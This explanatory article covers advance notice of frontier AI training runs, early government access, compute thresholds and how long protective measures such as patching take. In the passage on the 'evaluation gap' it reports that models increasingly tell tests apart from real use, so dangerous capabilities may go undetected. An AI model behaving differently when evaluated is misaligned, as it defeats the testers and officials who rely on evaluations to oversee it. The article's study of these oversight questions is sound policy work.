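# Advance notice of large AI training runs and early government access to frontier models

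## How a frontier model is built and what governments are told about it

Governments can learn of a powerful artificial intelligence model before the public does in two main ways. The first is advance notice, in which a developer tells officials that it is planning or already carrying out a large training run, the computation that produces a model. The second is early access, in which the developer lets officials use and test the model before its general release. Both arrangements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models, able to handle many kinds of task, at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

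Advance notice of training runs and early government access to models are both recent practices. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that before October 2023 only the companies knew the specifics of their frontier training runs, and the US government typically heard of a new model after its public announcement. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had already argued that this was too late, because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly.

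### The stages of a model's life

Few companies try to develop a leading system from scratch because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The stages overlap in practice, and a company may serve one model to customers while it trains the next.

To train a frontier model, a developer first needs thousands of specialised chips, connected in a cluster inside a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through computing power in large part because chips are physical goods that must be made, sold and installed, while data and software are easy to copy. The chip supplier, the power company and the data centre's owner can all know about a large cluster well before any model exists. The owner is often not the developer. In early 2024 Amazon, Microsoft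 and Google dominated the market for rented computing power outside China, and most major developers belonged to or partnered with one of them.

An outsider who follows data centre construction can estimate roughly how much computing capacity a developer will have. It is harder to tell what that capacity will be used for. Clusters also run finished models for customers, so a new data centre is weak evidence of a new model. Amazon's cloud division once said that running finished models made up 90% of its load.

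Before the run starts, engineers choose the model's design, assemble and filter the training data, and decide how many times the model will pass over each piece of it. Those choices largely determine how much arithmetic the run will need. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. People use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), a news article about the first US reporting rule, confused the two and gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second instead of 10^26 operations in total. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach that total.

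A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is useful because the developer can work out from the training plan whether a run will cross the threshold, before there is a model to test. But compute is only a rough proxy for ability, as Sastry and colleagues concede. The plan also cannot show which particular skills will emerge, and outsiders rarely see it.

Pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage, comes next. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a broad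 range of information but needs more work before it is much use to a customer. A cloud company that rents out the machines can see that one client is using an enormous amount of capacity for weeks, but it may not know what the client is training or how well the training is going.

Developers then refine the base model through fine-tuning, which trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and computer code, software can often check the outputs automatically. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this later training typically needs much less compute than pretraining. By 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that gains in capability came increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Officials who know only the size of the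 pretraining run therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

Around this time, developers also add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from causing harm. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests or install a filter that blocks harmful questions and answers. They also run capability evaluations, which are systematic tests of what the model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or give expert advice on handling a pathogen. Training and testing alternate until the company is satisfied with the results. The developer is therefore usually the first to see direct evidence of a new capability, and that evidence stays inside the company unless there is some arrangement for sharing it.

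A company can use a model without releasing it. Once a version works, employees can apply it to their own programming and research. Outsiders know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues find that this gap is especially large for systems used internally. Unless information leaked, a government with neither notice nor access could easily not know that such a model existed.

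Developers then release some models to a selected group of organisations. The US developer Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* used the programme as its example of an early release whose participants the US government might soon help to choose. At this point the public may know a model's name and read claims about its abilities, but only the developer, its partners and any government testers can check those claims.

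Developers release models to the public in either closed or open-weight form. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and people use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the company can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily. The difference matters greatly to governments because a finding that arrives after an open-weight release can help defenders prepare but can no longer change who has the model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026 and that the US government's testing centre published an assessment of it.

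Developers also change a model after release. They may fine-tune it again, connect it to new sources of information, or add software that lets it plan and use tools. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information about the model's capabilities comes to light. Users may notice a change in behaviour, but the developer knows what it altered. A government that tested an earlier version may be relying on outdated results.

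### Notice, access and licensing

Officials learn from a notice that a project exists, who is running it, and perhaps how large it is and when it should finish. Even that can be more than anyone outside the company knows. In January 2024, when OpenAI was saying little about a successor to GPT-4, its leading model, *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* suggested that the US government might be the first to learn when work or safety testing on GPT-5 began. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would also have to hand over their safety results. But all of this information comes from the developer, and early in a run there are no results to report.

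With early access, officials can test the model themselves. This gives them much better evidence, but only once there is a working model. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Finding no problems in testing makes a dangerous surprise after release less likely, but nobody can yet say with much confidence by how much.

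Neither advance notice nor early access, by itself, lets a government block the training or release of a model. For that it needs a licensing system, which requires developers to get official permission first. Anderljung and colleagues treat registration and reporting as ways to give regulators visibility, and licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisory authority with the power to penalise companies that break them. Supporters of licensing want regulators to be able to act before harm occurs. Critics, whose objections Sastry and colleagues summarise, expect licensing to shut out competitors, concentrate power and encourage large companies to capture their regulator.

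The first US reporting rule was compulsory, but it was not a licence, because a company that filed its report did not have to wait for approval. Under the current policy, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, developers may choose to give the government early access. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create one by statute. Until it does, officials who find something alarming during early access under the order can warn the developer, try to persuade it to wait, or use the remaining time to prepare defences, but the order gives them no power to block the release.

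### The government bodies involved

The main civilian testing body in the United States is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its condition in late 2026 was uncertain. Euronews reported in *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) that the centre had no head, was publishing no reports and was moving closer to the White House.

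Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes tests covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

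The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Its authority comes from binding law, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend largely on companies' cooperation.

### Main dates

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires US developers to report large training runs.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
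- **August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an online wiki, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the 2023 order, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.
- **2 August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
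- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary system of early access.

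## Deciding what advance knowledge is for

Early information about a model is useful to a government only if officials would act differently because of it. It makes sense to list the protective measures they might take, work out how long each one needs, and then decide how much warning to seek. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues that draws on interviews with 66 experts, lists many responses, from hardening the electricity grid to briefing friendly governments. "Dual-use capabilities" are abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. The list does not include how long each response would take. There are good measurements of how long it takes to install software fixes, but for most other measures one has to estimate the time from what the work involves.

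### Protective measures and the time they need

The most obvious use of a warning is to repair software. If a new model is good at finding flaws, defenders want to fix them before attackers can use a model like it. A software company has to write a correction, called a patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Installation is slow because organisations test patches first and often have to wait until they can shut a system down. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found a median of 43 days to full repair, up from 32 a year earlier. The 43 days is nearly as long as the median gap between one leading developer's frontier releases in 2026, which a tracker cited in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) put at 49 days.

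Protecting a model's weights from theft takes far longer, at least against the most capable thieves. Specialists rate this protection on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, while Level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's best state hackers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were around Levels 2 and 3. Level 5 requires new buildings, special hardware and closely vetted staff, which a developer has to plan years ahead. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it could take years even to create the option of protecting some models against states, because it is hard to secure a model that large numbers of untrusted people are using. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that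 level.

A notice that arrives when a training run begins is too late for that kind of construction but early enough for smaller steps, such as cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights or telling the developer which foreign groups are trying to break in. The large security investments have to be based on forecasts of what models will be able to do in several years.

Preparing to test a model takes months. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that testers can set aside staff if they know when training should end. Some tests also require staff with security clearances, such as the work CSET describes by CAISI and the US national laboratories, which uses classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. Background checks for a high-level US clearance usually take months, so a testing body that starts recruiting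 when the finished model arrives will not have those staff in time.

Biological risks have fewer quick fixes. A government worried that a model could help someone build a pathogen might ask companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. The companies could probably start checking customers more carefully within weeks, but a screen that only compares orders with the sequences of known pathogens could miss a newly designed one. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests that researchers and DNA companies develop screening that does not rely on similarity alone. This would take research, and getting every supplier to take part would probably also require a new rule. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner adds broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, though she stresses that she is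 not a biosecurity expert and means these as a sketch. Of these measures, at least the new drugs would take years to develop.

A government can brief its allies within days if it already has secure channels and permission to share. *Coordinated Disclosure* mentions the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as one possible channel. Permission may take longer, because the developer may have handed over its results in confidence, and in 2024 it was still unclear what the US and UK testing institutes could legally share under their own cooperation agreement. Allies also need time to respond, and they can do very little if a government holds a warning until the last week.

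Planning for economic effects probably needs the longest notice. Belfield suggests that schools, universities, job centres and retraining schemes could prepare if they knew that a powerful model was coming. But these institutions plan around school years and annual budgets, and news of a single training run would rarely be detailed enough to justify changing a course. A series of notices over several years might help more, because officials could see how fast training was growing. Job centres also can't use notices that are kept secret. Belfield gives this kind of preparation as a reason to publish training dates, but accepts that competitors could use them to work out when a product will appear.

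### When a warning is worth having

A warning has value only if it is credible, changes a decision and arrives earlier than the response time. The last condition is stricter for some measures than for others. A half-built secure data centre protects nothing, whereas every patched computer is a little safer even if the rest are not finished. One can put the conditions together as an expected value:

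V = max(0, p × s(L) × H − C − (1 − p) × F) − K

- **p** is the probability that the warning is correct.
- **L** is the lead time, and **s(L)** is the share of the harm that officials prevent by starting L days before release instead of on the day.
- **H** is the harm if they do not start early.
- **C** is the cost of the protective measure.
- **F** is the extra cost of a false alarm, such as lost trust in the next warning.
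- **K** is the cost of holding the secret.

The "max" means officials act when they expect a net benefit and otherwise carry on as before. If they carry on as before, or would have taken the same step on the same day anyway, they gain nothing from the warning. K sits outside the brackets because secrecy burdens the government whether or not it acts.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the share of vulnerable systems that organisations have patched after t days is 1 − e^(−t/60). Then 14 days of warning protect about 21% of systems, 30 days about 39% and 90 days about 78%. Suppose also that an attack on unpatched systems would do £1,000 million of damage, that the warning has a 10% chance of being right, and that damage falls in proportion to the share patched. Emergency patching costs £15 million, a false alarm costs another £5 million and secrecy costs £2 million.

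With 14 days' notice, patching prevents an expected £21 million of damage. Subtracting £15 million for the work and £4.5 million for the 90% chance of a false alarm leaves a gain of £1.5 million from acting. Secrecy costs £2 million, so the warning as a whole loses £0.5 million. Officials were right to act once they had the warning, but they would have done slightly better without the secret channel. The same calculation gives a gain of £17.5 million for 30 days' notice and £56.5 million for 90.

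Secrecy has drawbacks beyond the expense of secure rooms and cleared staff. *Coordinated Disclosure* notes that companies fear governments will leak their trade secrets, and that a central office holding reports on dangerous capabilities would be an attractive target for spies. Secrecy can also reduce s(L), because a hospital's computer staff cannot prepare for something they haven't been told about. CSET sees a possible case for officials to stay temporarily ambiguous about the most advanced capabilities, to give policymakers time to respond. It also finds strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive findings, since people outside government could then respond too, and excessive secrecy could create mistrust abroad.

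### How fast organisations really patch

The constant of 60 in the example puts the halfway point at about day 42, close to Verizon's median of 43 days, but the match is partly luck. Verizon also found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the known-exploited flaws they faced in 2025, so the median presumably covers only the repairs they finished. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, adds that the 43 days start when an organisation detects the flaw, which is not the same as when somebody warns the organisation.

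Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* provides a better check. It analyses more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one flaw on one machine, and all the flaws are in a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In 2025, 68.1% of these cases were still open a week after the flaw entered the catalogue. The share fell to 35.0% after 28 days, 20.6% after 91, 13.4% after 182 and 9.0% after 364. Qualys sells software for managing fixes, so it has an interest in making the problem look bad, but Verizon used its data too.

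Ordinary flaws stay open much longer. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports that organisations take 159 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities, a figure from an older study of more than 500 firms. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, also older, found a median of 100 days across nearly 300 organisations, with a quarter of flaws still open after a year.

The table compares these rates with the invented one. The figures for known-exploited flaws are interpolated between Qualys' measurements, and those for ordinary flaws are calculated by assuming a steady rate with a half-life of 159 days.

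| Lead time | Illustrative constant of 60 | Known-exploited flaws, 2025 (Qualys) | Ordinary flaws (Empirical Security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21% | about 44% | 6% |
| 30 days | 39% | about 65% | 12% |
| 90 days | 78% | about 79% | 32% |

No single constant fits the Qualys curve. The constant would have to be about 27 to match the curve at 28 days, about 58 at 91 days and about 151 at a year. Organisations fix the easy machines quickly, then get stuck on old systems, machines with no clear owner and machines too important to switch off. The curve also makes patching look somewhat faster than it was, because organisations had already patched about 14% of cases by the day of listing. The example's assumption that damage falls in line with patching is optimistic too, since attackers can search for the machines that are still unpatched.

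The gap between known-exploited and ordinary flaws matters more than the exact constant. An entry in CISA's catalogue identifies a particular flaw and confirms that somebody is using it. News that a company is training a model with strong hacking skills doesn't identify a particular flaw, so defenders can do little except hurry their normal work. At the ordinary rate, officials in the illustrative case would do better to ignore a 14-day or 30-day warning, because the patching would cost more than it was expected to save. Early access can help because testers can use the model to find particular flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them.

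Patching teams also have limited capacity. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the share of known-exploited cases still open at day 28 rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, even though the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. The workload had grown by 78%. If a new model found thousands of serious flaws at once, the backlog would probably grow further. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US government work with companies to decide which flaws to fix first.

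### Proposals for using early information

Researchers have proposed several ways to turn early information into protection. Belfield's starts earliest, before the training run. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" and to share details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, when publishing them would be unsafe or commercially damaging. Belfield works out what that promise could mean in practice. He expects the extra paperwork to be a small burden, because a company about to spend heavily on a run already knows when, where and how it will take place. His argument seems right for dates and computing power but is less convincing for expected capabilities, which he himself says nobody can predict perfectly.

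*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who should receive which information. Under its plan, details of how developers build and use their models would go only to governments. Findings about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but a developer would receive them only if it contributed its own. This rule gives companies a reason to join, and the shared findings can prompt developers to check their own models for problems found elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues also warn that governments would have to develop the expertise to interpret the reports, which takes significant time and talent.

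*Coordinated Disclosure* deals with a narrower event, the discovery that a particular model can do something dangerous. It borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw tell the people who can fix it before telling the public. The finder, who might be the developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, would report to a central coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for cyber or biological threats. Kolt and colleagues propose routinely telling other developers about risks, whereas this scheme tries to limit knowledge of a dangerous capability to those who need it. Telling more people may bring in more help, but it also increases the risk of a leak.

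The scheme works only if hostile groups either do not yet know that the capability is available or cannot get hold of a system that has it. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, the developer tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws for repair. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model but achieves little with it, largely because there was time to make the repairs. If the adversary had needed only two months, many of the machines would still have been vulnerable.

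In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues assume that a capability will spread and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm. People can avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for instance, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the messages, and limit what a thief could do with any stolen information. More kinds of warning are therefore useful. Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid reduce the damage from an attack even when the warning comes too late to prevent it. As an example of early action, Bernardi and colleagues cite the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws.

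Toner calls the time available for such work the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, often from a world-class computing cluster to a good laptop chip within a couple of years. She therefore thinks trying to keep such abilities from terrorists indefinitely would fail and require ever more intrusive surveillance. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by modestly delaying their spread, for example when the newest models stay private for a while. Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough, because several threats could arrive at once or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much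 better at hacking.

### Whether officials would act on an ambiguous warning

Early warnings about AI are rarely clear, and officials may not act on them. A worrying test result may be disputed, and a notice of a training run is even vaguer. *Coordinated Disclosure* quotes Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, who told Politico that before legislating he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Clear evidence does not guarantee action. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They blame poor communication between groups, institutions without the money or skill to respond, and weak international coordination.

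The usual reply is that officials do not need to be certain, because preparation is cheap and easy to reverse. CSET recommends "light-touch, low-cost measures", including sharing intelligence on cyber threats with developers. The think tank IFP similarly concluded in 2026 that some preparation for AI that automates AI research was justified despite substantial uncertainty about the risks. This argument is weaker for measures that cost more relative to the harm they would prevent. Leaving aside secrecy and any extra cost of false alarms, a measure is worth taking when p is greater than C ÷ (s(L) × H). A step that costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of harm is worth taking if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right. If the same step costs £25 million, the chance has to be above 50%.

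Many useful preparations take relatively little effort. Testers can adapt their tests to the next model if this one turns out to be harmless, and a patch also protects a computer against human hackers. Waiting for proof is risky in cybersecurity. Of 52 prominent flaws that Qualys examined, attackers had exploited half before public disclosure. But even these preparations take up people's time. Emergency patching pulls staff away from other repairs, and officials who receive a stream of vague alerts will learn to ignore them.

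The reply does not cover everything a government might want to do. A Level 5 data centre is expensive and irreversible. Delaying a product or restricting who can use it burdens people who had no part in the danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses nuclear weapons to show how heavy such burdens can become. Limiting their spread took international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical material that governments can try to control.

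Officials can handle ambiguous evidence more easily if they decide in advance which evidence will lead to which measure. Notice of an unusually large run might be enough for them to reserve testers and update their contacts at software companies. They might start emergency patching only if the model finds serious flaws in a test, and ask the developer to postpone release only after a second team has repeated the result. *Coordinated Disclosure* calls for response plans like this, written for specific capabilities and more detailed than the companies' existing policies.

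## Choosing which training runs and models trigger a notice

Officials who want to use notices of unusually large training runs for planning must first decide what size counts as unusual, or choose another way to pick which developers should report. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of a frontier model imposes unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. If the definition is too narrow, officials may not learn about a dangerous model until it is in the news. Governments and researchers have considered five kinds of trigger.

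| Trigger | Example of a line | When officials could first use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP in total | When the developer has planned the run |
| Measured capability | Success in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws | When there is a model to test |
| Size of developer or spending | $500 million in yearly revenue | Before any particular run |
| Size of computing cluster | 10^20 FLOP per second | When someone builds the cluster |
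| Use of AI to develop AI | No agreed measure | When AI does enough of the developer's research |

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers in its plan:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count towards N. For each token, the computer does two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller calculations.

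Training a planned model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about seven times the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the US threshold of 10^26. The US figure comes from the revoked 2023 executive order, and California and New York also use it, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

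Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, uses the same method when a developer has published both numbers. The method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 completes 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a fraction of their peak speed, called utilisation. If we assume 40% utilisation, 100,000 A100s would take about 67 days to train the model in the example.

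A cloud company knows how many chips its client rented and for how long, but it may have to guess the utilisation. For the same chips and 67 days, a utilisation of 30% would imply 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 50% would imply 9.0 × 10^25. Both figures are between the EU and US thresholds, so the guess makes no difference here. For a run close to the US threshold of 10^26, the guess could affect whether the developer has to report.

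If a developer publishes neither kind of information, outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. These estimates are accurate enough for counting the models above a threshold, but not for accusing a company of failing to report one.

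### Why a training plan reveals compute but not capability

Heim and Koessler point out that a developer has to choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance to budget for a training run. Capability is much harder to predict. Researchers have found regular relationships, called "scaling laws", between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text or other data. But loss is an average, so an official can infer little from it about any particular skill. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, then improved again. On others, it seemed to jump, sometimes only because the test gave no credit for a nearly right answer. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can cope.

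An official who sees a plan for a training run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP can reasonably expect the model to be better than one trained with similar methods and a third of the compute, but cannot assume it will have any particular skill.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a notice and a closer look, and then to base most of the safety measures on tests. In general, they think a cruder measure of risk should lead to less burdensome and less final requirements. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users.

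Compute is easy to calculate, available early and hard to fake. A company could make a model do worse on one test without making it much less useful, but a large cut in training compute usually produces a worse model. A cloud provider can also check compute without seeing the model's design or data. More compute also costs more money, so a high compute threshold leaves out most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at a price they call optimistic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise argues that the burden would be low because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

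Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds create sharp boundaries. A company planning a run of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP could drop 3% of its training data, avoid the EU threshold and lose almost nothing in performance. Heim and Koessler's claim about evasion therefore holds only for large cuts. This matters less if the threshold is well below the models that officials worry about most, because a company training one of those models would have to give up a lot of performance to stay under it.

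Heim and Koessler distinguish compute thresholds set above, at and below the current frontier. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the US threshold, so that threshold was aimed at future models with unknown abilities. The EU threshold already covered models such as GPT-4. A threshold below the frontier gives a margin of safety but produces more notices about models that turn out to be harmless.

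The case is weaker for specialised biology models. The 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, which means many more groups can afford to train them, and data quality matters more than it does for general models.

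### Where training compute misses capability

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) questions whether compute would remain a useful filter. He cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs, and an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, of which leading models were already using around 15 trillion. Meanwhile, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were still improving. He argues that if progress no longer depended on ever larger pretraining runs, more companies could reach the frontier in more ways, and regulators would find it harder to know which ones to watch.

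The largest training runs kept growing. Epoch AI's estimates rise from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. By late 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was putting leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Developers of the best models would therefore still easily exceed either threshold. Caputo's worry applies more to models below the thresholds, which can be made more capable in several ways.

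**Reinforcement learning.** Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and 14% was the most they knew of for any large model. That advice looks dated now that more of the gains come from later training. In the 7.2 × 10^25 example, an extra 14% brings the total to 8.2 × 10^25, still under the US threshold. An extra 39% takes it over, so whether the developer has to report would depend on whether the rule counts later training. A recital in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* also adds fine-tuning to pretraining. A stricter option is a separate threshold for later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposals for international agreements, lists one by Scher that would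 prohibit later training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

Counting this compute takes more care. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The hardware method avoids the problem because it counts all the work the chips do.

**Extra computation at the time of use.** A model can often do better if it computes for longer before answering, or tries many answers and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold rules attach no obligations to this "inference" compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

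S = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training and inference compute are weighted equally, ten times more compute at the time of use would make up for ten times less in training. The paper describes the measure as imperfect, and it also has a practical drawback for advance notice. The training plan doesn't fix inference compute, and users can choose a different amount for every question, so the developer would have no definite figure to report. Inference is better handled during testing, by letting the model work on hard tasks for as long as a determined attacker could afford.

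Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, to reproduce much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. Training a student model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Models below that threshold can still be strong. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, yet it is much better at mathematics than GPT-4, which used more. But somebody has to train the larger model first. If that developer filed a notice, officials already know that the ability may be coming, although they may not know who else will soon have it. If the larger model was trained abroad or in secret, they get no such warning.

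**Fine-tuning of existing models.** A company can download an open-weight model and train it further on examples of successful hacking. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos on two related methods, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an already trained model. Requiring a notice for every modified version would bring regulators a huge number of notices from small companies about trivial changes, but exempting all modified versions could cause regulators to miss a dangerous one. Epoch AI reports that EU discussions in 2024 pointed towards covering a modified model only if the changes significantly altered its risk. That is sensible, but it depends on testing the modified model's capabilities, which the company making the changes may never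 do.

**Gains in algorithmic efficiency.** Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 could be matched with 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then be eight times too high to cover the newer model. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they also have reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above it are harmless, and cheaper chips allow smaller companies to train models that exceed it.

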